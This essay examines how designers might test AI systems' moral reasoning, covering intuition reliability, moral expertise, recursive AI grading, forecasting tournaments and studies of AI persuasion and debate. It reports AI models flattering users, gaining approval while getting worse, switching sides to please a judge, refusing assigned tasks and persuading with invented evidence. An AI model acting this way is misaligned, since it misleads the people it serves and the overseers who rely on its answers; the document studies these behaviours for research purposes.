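Irikefe thinks the missing theory already exists, and that it says people judge philosophers' cases with the same abilities they use every day. Jennifer Nagel compares judging whether a character in a story knows something to seeing that a friend looks sad. Timothy Williamson thinks we imagine the situation and work out what would be true in it, as we do when we wonder what would have happened if we had missed a train. Irikefe prefers to describe the ability as a skill, learned from other people, of noticing which facts are reasons for a judgement.

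If the ability is the same, its everyday record should carry over as long as the conditions in which it normally works still hold. An ordinary chess player can make sense of an unfamiliar position, but not if someone has changed how the pieces move. Irikefe therefore restricts the claim to *mundane* cases, which could easily happen given how the world is now, even if they rarely do. Winning a lottery is mundane because only a few balls would have to fall differently, but teleportation is not.

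In one mundane case, Paul Jones's wife Mary hasn't come home, so he phones a hospital and learns that it has a patient named Mary Jones. The patient is a stranger, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital. Paul believes, correctly and for a good reason, that his wife is in hospital, but most philosophers say he doesn't know it. Machery and colleagues put this case to people in 23 countries, and roughly 70% to 90% in each place agreed with those philosophers. Irikefe also cites several failures to replicate an earlier finding that people judged another such case differently depending on which case they had read before it.

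Those results show that the judgements are stable, but a stable judgement can still be wrong, just as a kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high gives the same wrong weight in all 23 countries. Irikefe leaves it to experiments to settle which cases produce reliable judgements. Without known correct answers, though, an experiment of this kind can show that a judgement is unreliable but not that it is reliable. Researchers have found that the order of the cases affects professional philosophers' moral judgements too.

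The restriction to mundane cases, such as experiments on pigs, also excludes many of the questions a long reflection would be meant to address. Examples include the choice between ten billion very happy people and a trillion whose lives are barely worth living, and the rights of a digital mind that can make a thousand copies of itself. Even if Irikefe is right, the argument supports our judgement best on questions that resemble those we already face.

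### How to recognise a moral expert

People who cannot assess an argument sometimes rely on whoever has the best record. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but the philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that there is nothing uncontroversial to check moral judgements against. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, reports a second part of her argument, that long study hasn't led moral philosophers to agree. McGrath allows that there may be moral experts, and that you may be one, but denies that anyone is in a position to identify them.

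Anyone who needs a moral expert's advice knows too little ethics to verify it, a difficulty Michael Cholbi has called the *credentials problem*. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), Cholbi considers a reply based on physics. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, and nobody knows how to reconcile them, but we still trust physicists. Perhaps we could also trust moral experts without knowing which moral theory is true. Cholbi answers that we trust physicists despite their disagreement because their rival theories make successful predictions. Moral theories can be tested only against moral judgements about cases, and people look for a moral expert mostly when they disagree about those judgements or don't know what to think.

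Cholbi therefore thinks a moral expert must know the correct moral theory and use it to explain their advice. This makes the expert more useful but no easier to identify, because anyone who could tell which theory was correct would already have solved most of the problem.

Some philosophers propose checking more directly, by seeing how people's lives go after they take someone's advice. This might work for advice about a quarrel or a marriage, if doing the right thing usually makes the people involved better off. It wouldn't work for the pigs, because they are harmed by bad advice but can't complain about it.

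Sherman's answer to McGrath is more useful to a designer. We can often tell that someone is *less* reliable without having an expert to compare them with. McGrath came to accept that abolitionists had good reason to distrust their opponents, because many of those opponents made money from slavery. We can't check directly whether money distorts moral judgement, but we know that it distorts judgement on questions we can check, and we have no reason to think that moral judgement is an exception.

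The reasoning that Weinberg and colleagues describe can also be used to discredit a source, which requires much less than certifying one. If an AI system changes its answers to factual questions according to what the user seems to want, that is a good reason to distrust its moral answers too. But consistent factual answers don't assure a realist that the system's moral answers are true.

The problem also affects how far people should defer to an AI system they believe is better at ethics. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, presents deference as a difficulty for realists. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is permissible purely because someone said so. Yet if there are moral facts that some people are better at discovering, taking an expert's word about them should be no odder than taking a geographer's word that Tartu is in Estonia.

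*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that the oddity comes from deferring to someone who is no better placed to know than we are. The paper separates this from deferring to someone who knows more facts or has less reason to be biased. For example, a teacher who is angry with a disruptive student can sensibly ask a colleague what grade the student's essay deserves. People could defer to an AI system for similar reasons if tests showed that it knew more about pigs or was less swayed by self-interest. To defer to it about how much the pigs' pain matters, they would need evidence of a further advantage, and the check that McGrath says is missing would have supplied that evidence.

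### Letting each generation grade the next

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan in which philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers modify the systems to earn better grades. If philosophers can recognise work somewhat above their own level, this should produce systems that are better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation, and the process repeats. The graders reward skill and try to ignore whether they agree with the conclusions, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion can be a sign of faulty reasoning.

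The argument here rests on philosophers' established ability to recognise good philosophy. Many people who could never have written Derek Parfit's books can tell that they are very good. The argument assumes that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it at every level of skill. A reader at Forethought asks why anyone should believe that. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that recognising it might stop being easier at some level, but would be a little surprised if the change were abrupt.

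The theory is very plausible for mathematics, where following a proof is usually easier than finding it. It is less clear what the graders recognise in philosophy. Many of Parfit's admirers think some of his main conclusions are false, so their admiration can't show that they recognised the truth. Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that the ideal Kantian is neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. The ladder might then produce increasingly brilliant defenders of incompatible views.

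A fault in the first graders could also pass to every later generation without anyone noticing. Suppose they slightly prefer elegant theories to awkward true ones. The first AI systems learn to produce elegant theories and to reward them in their successors. Every generation gets good grades because it shares its graders' taste. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving a sound standard, and later graders never repaired the damage, the standard would survive ten handovers only about 60% of the time. Kenton and colleagues needed an answer key to see that their model was getting worse while its approval rose.

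Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several lines of AI systems and trusting the answers they converge on. This would catch faults that arose in only one line, but not faults that all the lines inherited from the same philosophers.

Developers could test the ladder in mathematics first. They could start with graders who know only school mathematics and have no access to the proof checker, run the ladder for ten generations, and then use the checker on the last generation's proofs. If the proofs were bad, it would be hard to defend using the ladder for ethics. Good proofs would be weaker evidence in its favour, because a mathematician can demonstrate a mistake to a less able grader in a way that a moral philosopher often can't.

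### Shulman's contest

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a plan that doesn't depend on philosophers' grades. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that people pay too little attention to what advanced AI could do in fields they now leave to subjective judgement, such as philosophy, history and foreign affairs.

Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan and considers it arguably the most promising available. Developers would train several superintelligent AI systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules of reasoning. The systems might differ in whether they favor intuitions about particular cases or general principles, and simple theories or theories that fit the data more closely. They would compete on questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, where people can check the answers. People would then ask the winners the questions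 that can't be checked, perhaps combining several winners' answers so that one system's quirks matter less.

The record of checked answers is now much larger and firmer than any set of philosophers' opinions. Whether it carries over to ethics depends on the assumption that rules of reasoning that find the truth in checkable fields will also find it in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog has doubts about this, because success in science may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may require starting with the right intuitions.

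We can use the odds formula for filters to see how much this matters. Suppose 20 of 100 systems have sound moral starting points, and the contest selects the best ten.

| How moral soundness relates to winning | Sound systems among the ten winners |
|---|---|
| Sound systems are three times as likely to win | About 4 |
| Soundness makes no difference | About 2 |
| Sound systems are a third as likely to win | Fewer than 1 |

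In the second row, the contest identifies ten excellent reasoners but provides no evidence about their values, because a system that is indifferent to pigs can predict the weather as well as one that cares about them.

The first row is possible if the same faults cause errors in both kinds of question. For example, people often neglect scale because they can't picture the difference between a thousand deaths and a million. That could distort a forecast as well as a moral judgement, so a contest that eliminated it would improve both. This is a plausible explanation of how a contest could help with both kinds of question, but it covers only one fault.

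The third row is also possible. Physicists have done well by preferring simple theories. But if several different things matter morally, a system that strongly favors simple theories might conclude that only pleasure does, and dismiss every contrary intuition as noise. Its record in physics would make the mistake more convincing. Nobody could tell from the contest results which row applied.

One fix proposed in the readers' discussion at Forethought is to add questions from ethics and philosophy whose answers we are already confident about. Such questions would expose a system whose answers condoned slavery. But systems trained on human writing will have learned which answers people expect, so nearly all of them would probably pass, and the questions wouldn't help us choose between them. The reader who had criticised the plan also pointed out that somebody must still decide which answers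 are right, and by what method.

That reader thinks we should check whether the rules of reasoning themselves seem plausible for the subject. A designer could do this before the contest by writing down why each rule should help with moral questions. The justification is obvious for "Notice when two cases differ only in who benefits," but the designer would need to argue for "Prefer the theory with the fewest basic principles."

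### Whether training will leave philosophy behind

Wei Dai has a more general worry, that AI systems' power to change the world could far outpace their ability to think about what they should do with it. Dai expects AI systems to improve fastest where feedback is quick and accurate. In mathematics and programming, developers can have a program check each proof or run the code, so a system can learn from thousands of attempts. In philosophy, the grades have to come from people or from models that imitate them, and these graders are slow or unreliable and often disagree. Dai has compared the uneven progress to early image generators, which could produce an impressive portrait but give the person six fingers.

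If Dai is right, an excellent record in mathematics is weaker evidence of an AI system's ability in ethics than it first appears. We normally take a person's success in a difficult subject as a sign of general intelligence. But the more a system's success comes from millions of checked attempts in that subject, the less we can infer about its ability in subjects where it had no checked attempts.

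Bentham's Bulldog draws encouragement from human evolution. Natural selection favoured a general ability to reason, not skill at philosophical puzzles, yet people later used that ability to discover what was wrong with logical positivism, the once-popular theory that unverifiable claims are meaningless. Training on checkable tasks might likewise produce philosophical skill as a by-product. Progress could be fast, because philosophers rarely need to wait for experiments. The comparison is less reassuring about ethics, where Street used the same evolutionary history to argue that realists have no reason to trust our judgements.

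A different reply starts from Williamson's view that philosophy is much more like other sciences than most people think. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an online essay from April 2026, applies this view to AI. As the essay presents it, Williamson sees philosophy as a science but not a natural one, like mathematics and computer science. If AI can automate the natural and formal sciences, it should also be able to automate philosophy, unless philosophy is exceptional after all. The essay's author isn't persuaded and thinks Dai is more likely to be right.

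In the comments below the essay, one reader objects that we understand science and mathematics far better than we understand philosophy. Logic and set theory describe, however imperfectly, what a mathematical proof is. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours hypotheses a short computer program can express, does something similar for science. We have no comparable account of philosophy. Another reader thinks philosophers get stuck in wrong answers more easily, because their contradictions are harder to spot than those in mathematics and observation doesn't correct their mistakes.

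Williamson and Dai could both be right, since Williamson's claim is about what sort of subject philosophy is and Dai's is about how developers train AI systems. Even among the sciences, a field with a proof checker will probably advance sooner than one whose researchers wait decades for a telescope. Williamson's view gives some reason to expect that AI will be good at philosophy eventually. But a designer would be relying on the claim that a system which is good at mathematics now is also good at philosophy now, and Williamson's view doesn't establish that.

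The philosopher Avner Baz has made a similar complaint about human philosophers. He says that someone who misjudges a real situation is liable to be proved wrong by events, whereas a philosopher who misjudges an invented one will at worst face disagreement from other philosophers. Irikefe answers that contact with reality doesn't guarantee good judgement. In a survey of almost 700 Americans, researchers showed photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Among Trump voters, 15% chose the half-empty picture from Trump's inauguration, compared with 3% of people who hadn't voted.

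The survey shows that people can ignore feedback when they have a reason to, but not that people or AI systems can become reliable without feedback. It also suggests a further danger, that systems trained on human approval would learn to choose the half-empty picture if enough users wanted them to.

### What happened when forecasters tried to persuade each other

Researchers can measure whether people who do well on checkable questions have different views about uncheckable ones. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions) and 80 experts, most of whom studied threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They forecast events over the next few years and estimated the chance that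 various disasters would happen by 2100.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and afterwards in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate short-term forecasts and persuasive explanations. They couldn't wait until 2100 to score the long-term forecasts, so they also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

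The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The gap was widest for extinction caused by AI, where the medians were 3% for AI experts and about 0.4% for superforecasters. Months of argument hardly moved either group, even though the participants were good at reasoning, had incentives to persuade one another and wrote a huge amount.

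This is awkward for anyone who hopes that a long argument between able people will settle a question. The participants resisted arguments on both sides, so in terms of a filter, both acceptance rates were low, although at least one group must have been badly wrong about the evidence it had. This failure differs from the one people usually fear, which is that clever arguments will persuade people of false conclusions.

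By 2025, enough of the short-term questions had resolved for the institute to score them. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and forecasters' accuracy had no clear relationship to how much long-term risk they expected. Selecting the most accurate forecasters to learn who was right about extinction would therefore have left much the same mixture of optimists and pessimists. This result is the second row of the table for Shulman's contest.

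The result is not conclusive. The institute could score only a few dozen questions, and nearly all the participants were capable people, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship. The result is still discouraging, because long-term forecasts are much closer to short-term forecasts than ethical judgments are. Both kinds of forecast are about facts, and if humanity survives to 2100, people will know that it did.

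The scores also depended on the subject. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given about a 2% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. A judge who went by people's records in earlier competitions would have sided with the superforecasters about the danger from AI, while one who went by their forecasts of AI progress would have leaned towards the experts. Both judges could have said they were relying on past accuracy, so anyone who runs a contest like Shulman's should choose the questions, and explain why those are the relevant ones, before seeing which moral views the winners hold.

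## Testing whether opposite conclusions can be sold equally well

A good record on checkable questions may not carry over to ethics, so designers also need tests they can run on moral questions. One test is whether the process that convinced people of a conclusion could have convinced similar people of the opposite. Suppose an AI system persuades an audience that experiments on pigs are wrong. If it can persuade a similar audience just as strongly that they are permissible, the first audience's change of mind reflects the side the system was told to take and is not evidence about whether the experiments are wrong.

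### Persuasion that serves any side

The usual terms for this idea come from *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex. An *asymmetric* weapon is stronger in the hands of whoever is right, while a *symmetric* one serves both sides equally. Violence is symmetric, and so are documentaries. A health agency can film a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by research the company paid for. If both hire good film-makers, both films will convince people, whatever the truth about smoking. Alexander says a side that relies on such methods can at best hope to win "by coincidence".

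Alexander's example of an asymmetric weapon is logical debate between people who are charitable, intelligent and wise, which Alexander admits may never happen. Logic done properly is supposed to prove only true things, but a valid moral argument can start from a false moral premise and reach a false conclusion. Debate favours the right side of a moral question only if people are more likely to reject false moral premises than true ones, and we don't know whether they are.

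Symmetric methods can also favor one side for reasons outside the method itself. Alexander points out that antifascists could probably beat fascists in a fight because they outnumber them, and that they outnumber them because people had already rejected fascism on its merits. An advocate may likewise do well because the audience already leans that way. The audience may have come to lean that way through good arguments or through skilled film-making.

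### Running the test

A two-sided persuasion test needs no answer key. It could go like this:

1. Write down a question and two opposing answers, in words that supporters of each would accept.
2. Ask people how far they agree with the first answer, from 0 to 100, and divide them at random into three groups.
3. Have an advocate argue for the answer with the first group and against it with the second. The third group talks about something unrelated.
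4. Use the same advocate on both sides, with the same limits on time and length, and check that it really argued for the side it was given.
5. Ask everyone the question again.

The results give two shifts and a gap:

shift for = average after the case for − control average

shift against = control average − average after the case against

gap = shift for − shift against

Suppose the answer is that experiments on pigs are wrong. The control group ends at 50%, the group that heard the case for it ends at 62%, and the group that heard the case against it ends at 45%. The case for it shifted people by 12 percentage points and the case against it by 5, a gap of 7.

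| | Shift for | Shift against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case persuades more | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Both cases persuade equally | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Neither case persuades | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is zero when neither case persuades and also when both do. The process is harmless but useless if neither persuades, but if both do, the audiences finish 24 points apart, so whoever appoints the advocate largely chooses the conclusion.

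The test works without an answer key because one of the two answers is true, even if we can't tell which. If the two sides persuade equally well on every question, the true side persuades no better than the false side. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, if we use shifts in place of acceptance rates. A single advocate's success can therefore be evidence of truth only if one side persuades better than the other on some questions.

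Designers should look at the gap on each question before averaging. Which answer counts as "for" is arbitrary, so a process that favoured the true side by 10 points on every question could have gaps of +10 on half of them and −10 on the other half, which average to zero.

The test also needs a lot of people. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, three groups of 500 will measure the gap only to within about 5 points either way. The control average enters the calculation twice, so it helps to make the control group larger than the other two. Doubling it to 1,000 reduces the margin to a little over 4 points.

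A gap shows that something favours one side with this audience and this advocate, but not that the advantage comes from truth. The audience may already have believed most of the premises on one side. People who start at 80 have more room to move down than up. The advocate may have practised one case more, or one answer may be more respectable to give. Repeating the test with different audiences helps separate these explanations. If the case for the pigs does better among farmers, patients and vegetarians alike, prior opinion about animals is a less likely explanation, though a prejudice that all three groups share would produce the same result.

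### Conspiracy theories, where we know who is right

Researchers can check the test itself on topics where one side is known to be wrong. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth for at least two months. The model had argued only one side, so the study did not show whether the true side had an advantage. When Costello and colleagues later had a model argue both sides, they found the near-tie described earlier.

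The researchers chose people who were unsure about the theory they had named, with an average belief of about 55, and randomly assigned them to a side. Comparing believers with sceptics would have been less informative, because the two groups differ in many other ways. The researchers repeated the test with an ordinary version of the same model, GPT-4o, and with newer models that they allowed to invent evidence.

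| Model | Shift towards the theory | Shift away from it | Advantage of the case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | +9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

Nearly all the theories were false, so the last column measures how much the truth helped. Its sign differs between models. Someone who ran a moral version of the test with only Gemini might therefore conclude that one side had the better case, while someone who used Claude might conclude the opposite.

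GPT-5.2 gave a quite different result. When told to promote the theories, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. The very large advantage for truth in these shifts came from the model's refusal to argue the other side and had little to do with listeners' ability to recognise a bad argument. A model trained to reject a moral position would produce the same pattern whether or not the position was false, so the test has to check that the model argued for the side it was assigned.

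That check also changes how we should read the most effective remedy, which was telling the model to use only accurate arguments. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead. Among comparable conversations where it did as it was told, the truth's advantage was only about 3 points, roughly half the overall figure.

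Accurate claims did not guarantee an accurate conclusion either. Costello and colleagues found that, among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, those promoting a theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. An advocate can select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would make them look innocent, and fact-checkers would have nothing to object to. A moral advocate could do the same with individually reasonable observations about pigs.

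Listeners' ratings of the arguments did not show which side was right. In the first experiment, people who heard the case for a theory rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.84 among people who heard the case against. They also reported learning more new information. Costello and colleagues suggest that the case for a theory may have seemed more informative because it was unexpected. Listeners also found the model less adversarial when it argued for a theory, perhaps because it was affirming something they already found half plausible.

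The truth did have a clear advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the experiment with the newer models, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. Among those who heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok argued for the theories, the share who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance.

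People may be more careful about what they say in public because they don't want to look foolish. This caution favors the truth when the false view looks foolish, but on a moral question it would favor whatever view is respectable. It would have done little to help abolitionists in a slave-owning town. Anyone designing a test that counts public votes should therefore also collect private answers, and be suspicious if one side's advantage appears only in the votes.

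### Politics

Hackenburg and colleagues' study in *Science* in December 2025, the largest test of AI persuasion in politics, covered 707 policy positions. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

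The 707 positions were politically balanced, so the 9.4-point average is a fair measure of how persuasive the models were. But it can't show whether opposing positions were equally easy to sell. The average would still be 9.4 if half the positions moved people 14.4 points and the other half 4.4.

The study gives better evidence about whether accurate claims persuade people more than inaccurate ones, and they don't seem to. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from the previous August, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Telling the newer version to concentrate on facts and evidence reduced that share from 78% to 62%. Training open-source models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by almost 5 points without making them noticeably more persuasive. Each additional claim, accurate or not, was associated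 with a further shift of about 0.3 points, so a fair two-sided test should give both advocates the same number of claims as well as words.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported separately how well models argued for and against a policy. In its second experiment, about 6,000 Americans discussed either a $15 federal minimum wage or cheaper in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The leading models of late 2025 always argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people taking its side.

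| Model | Arguing for the policy, with opponents | Arguing against it, with supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

Every model was roughly twice as persuasive when it argued for the policy, which in both cases was the more left-wing position. Opponents of each policy heard the case for it and supporters heard the case against it, so the result doesn't establish that the arguments for a higher minimum wage, for example, are better than those against it. Chen and colleagues list several explanations that they can't tell apart. The models may be better at arguing for left-wing positions, conservatives may be easier to persuade, the recruitment website may attract unusual conservatives, or the result may be specific to these two policies.

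An experiment on the 2024 presidential election has the same difficulty. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, while the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. Recruiting undecided people and randomly assigning them to a side, as Costello and colleagues did, would remove the difference between the audiences, but the models might still be better at arguing for one candidate.

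Chen and colleagues also disagree with Hackenburg and colleagues about why AI persuades. In their study, the same instruction to concentrate on information made Claude somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They rated the conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest association with changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers had no clear association. Acknowledging uncertainty and trade-offs was associated with smaller changes. These associations may not be causal, since a model may hedge more with someone who is already resisting. But if hedging does reduce persuasion, a process that keeps the most convincing arguments will tend to discard those presented along with their weaknesses, whichever side they support.

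### Moral questions argued by AI

When a judge hears both sides at once, as in AI debate, the experimenter can have two debaters argue a question, then swap positions, and check whether the judge favors the same debater or the same position both times. Unlike the debates described earlier, those that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* had no answer key.

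The researchers began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with some contested matters of opinion. They put each question to four models several times and in different words, and dropped any on which a model's answer changed with the wording. On the remaining 145, each model had a settled position, which the researchers treat as its prior belief. Every pair of models then debated every question from both sides, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

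All four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had given beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate, that lies are harder to defend than to refute. A less encouraging explanation is that a model defending its own view may usually have been defending the judge's view too. Models trained on similar text tend to have similar opinions, and the models in these tests consistently ranked obeying the law above keeping a promise.

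The judge's verdicts fit that explanation. In the debates where both sides wrote their arguments simultaneously, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, covering every pairing of models on both sides. On average, 84.5% of them favoured the same position, whereas random verdicts would give about 58%. Even when the judge heard only one advocate, who argued for one position in some sessions and for the other in the rest, 77.7% of its verdicts on a question favoured the same position. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs explain much of this agreement.

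A stable verdict could mean that one position has the better arguments, or that the judge ignored the debate, since such a judge would score 100%. Asking the judge for an answer before each debate would help distinguish the two, and Carro and colleagues suggest measuring judges' prior beliefs in future work. If the verdict repeats the earlier answer, the debate has added nothing. If judges who started on opposite sides move towards the same position, that position is more likely to have the better arguments.

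The researchers also had another model, GPT-5, compare pairs of arguments that a single debater had written for the two sides of a question, without telling it which side the debater believed. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the debater's own position as clearer and more relevant, and those arguments usually offered more evidence. So the side that won more debates had the lower-rated arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending something one doesn't believe takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, though they doubt that the comparison extends to AI. A designer who distrusts verdicts can't just replace them with scores for argument quality, because the two would often have led to opposite answers on these questions, and the listeners in Costello and colleagues' study gave the higher scores to the false side.

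The judge also favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters took turns, and this effect was clear in five of the six pairings of models. When the researchers described the judge as someone who would disagree with a model's position and let the model choose its side, the model often switched to the side the judge would agree with. If AI advocates can choose what to argue, people will tend to hear arguments that support the views they already have.

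Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, varied the debaters' characters instead. They chose 131 everyday disputes on which human raters had been divided, all from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Models played characters with an assigned age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. When two characters disagreed about who was to blame, they argued for up to five rounds, stopping early if they agreed.

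When debates ended in agreement, characters who were disagreeable or closed to new ideas were more likely to have their original answer adopted. Friedkin and Bullo's model of influence would predict this, since people who are hard to persuade pull others towards their view. Nothing suggests that disagreeable people are better at judging who wronged whom. If one advocate in a two-sided test were stubborn and the other accommodating, the stubborn one's side would be more persuasive for reasons unrelated to the question, so each advocate should argue both sides.

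Most of the models also assigned blame to the person telling the story, whatever character the models were playing, although the human raters had been evenly split. If a designer rehearsed the two-sided test with these models as the audience, the case against the storyteller would probably do better because of this tendency in the models.

### A contest to raise donations

In *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, with McVey and May, tested whether moral arguments lead people to give money to charity. They gave participants a philosophical argument for donating, a story about a child whose life donations had improved, both, or an unrelated text. In three of the four experiments, participants had a 10% chance of winning $10 and could promise some of it to charity. The stories worked better than the arguments, as Schwitzgebel reports in his blog post *Narrative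 Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022).

The arguments may have been poor. Schwitzgebel explains in Nautilus that he and the psychologist Fiery Cushman therefore held a contest to find the argument that would raise donations most. Entries couldn't rely heavily on stories or emotion, although even a plain description of suffering has some emotional effect. About a hundred people entered. In *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, Schwitzgebel, Kirstan Brodie and colleagues report that people who read one of the five most promising arguments gave about $1 more than people who read a control text.

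In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer write that $25 can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and that most people would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. Surely, they argue, another child's suffering matters more than a thousandth as much. Readers can check the price of the treatment, but the argument also depends on the comparison between children, which no one can check.

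Another experiment, *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, found that an argument could increase giving. The argument used Singer's comparison between giving to charity and ruining one's clothes to rescue a child from a shallow pond. Reasoned arguments can therefore change what people do with their money, at least when someone has selected good ones. This offers some hope that a long reflection could affect behaviour.

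The contest doesn't show that the arguments are right, because everyone in it argued for the same conclusion. A talented writer might do equally well with a dry argument that charity lets governments neglect their duties, or that people may spend what they earn as they like. Stories could also serve either side, since someone could as easily write about an official who stole the donations. A second contest could test the opposite conclusion by offering the same prize for the argument that *lowers* donations most. The organisers would have to make sure that the control group gives enough for a drop in donations to be measurable. Otherwise, the arguments against giving would look weak because people were already keeping most of the money.

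## Testing whether judgements are consistent and stable

A two-sided persuasion test needs an advocate and an audience, but designers can also learn from a set of judgements on its own. They can check whether the judgements are consistent with each other and whether they stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. If a panel permits an experiment on pigs in the morning and forbids the same experiment in the afternoon, one of its verdicts is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which.

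### Making judgements fit together

Reflective equilibrium, whose starting intuitions Cummins thought nobody could calibrate, is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, divides it into three stages:

1. Collect your initial judgements about a subject.
2. Look for principles that would account for them.
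3. Where judgements and principles conflict, revise either of them, and keep going until everything fits.

Suppose someone believes that a surgeon may not kill one patient to give the organs to five others, but also likes the principle that we should do whatever saves the most lives. They could give up either one, or add an exception to the principle and see whether it conflicts with their other beliefs. Supporters of the method say little about how to choose, beyond suggesting that people weigh how sure they are of each judgement against how much the principle explains.

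John Rawls, who named the method of reflective equilibrium, admitted only *considered judgements* at the first stage. These are judgements that people hold confidently and stably, and that they make when they are not upset or frightened and do not stand to gain from the answer. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, would drop the confidence requirement. A person might tentatively accept what one principle implies in ten cases, but be certain of a single judgement that favours a rival principle. If only confident judgements count, the ten tentative ones are ignored and the rival principle wins.

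A *narrow* equilibrium covers only judgements and principles about the subject. To reach a *wide* one, people must also consider rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and relevant beliefs about other things, such as psychology or the role of morality in society. Most supporters prefer the wide version because it gives people more chances to discover that an intuition rests on a mistake. Norman Daniels added that the background theories need support from a separate set of judgements, because otherwise people would be counting the same intuition twice.

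### Many coherent systems

People can start from terrible judgements and still reach an equilibrium. Cath discusses Kelly and McGrath's example of someone convinced that morality occasionally requires us to kill at random. This person could be calm, well informed and disinterested, and so meet all of Rawls's conditions.

Cath replies that it depends on what else the person believes. If their other moral beliefs are like ours, the belief about killing will conflict with nearly all of them and should soon disappear. It could survive if the person has many other beliefs that are just as strange, or is far surer of this one than of anything else. Cath suspects that we call the belief unreasonable partly because we know good reasons against it, which the person may not have. Kelly and McGrath's remedy is to start only from judgements that people are justified in holding, but this requires someone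 to know which judgements those are.

A related complaint is that the method doesn't settle which theory to accept. Knight thinks this wrongly assumes that we could settle it without relying on anyone's judgement. Knight also wants people to seek out experiences that correct for their background. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women. The film could change a prejudice that no argument would, but somebody has to suspect the prejudice before they can choose the film.

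These replies defend the method as a way of forming reasonable beliefs. Cath reports that its supporters typically concede that it may not lead to the truth. In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) ran computer simulations of the method and found that it increased agreement but did not produce a unique result. Freivogel concludes that more than one system can be justified, but not that every system can be.

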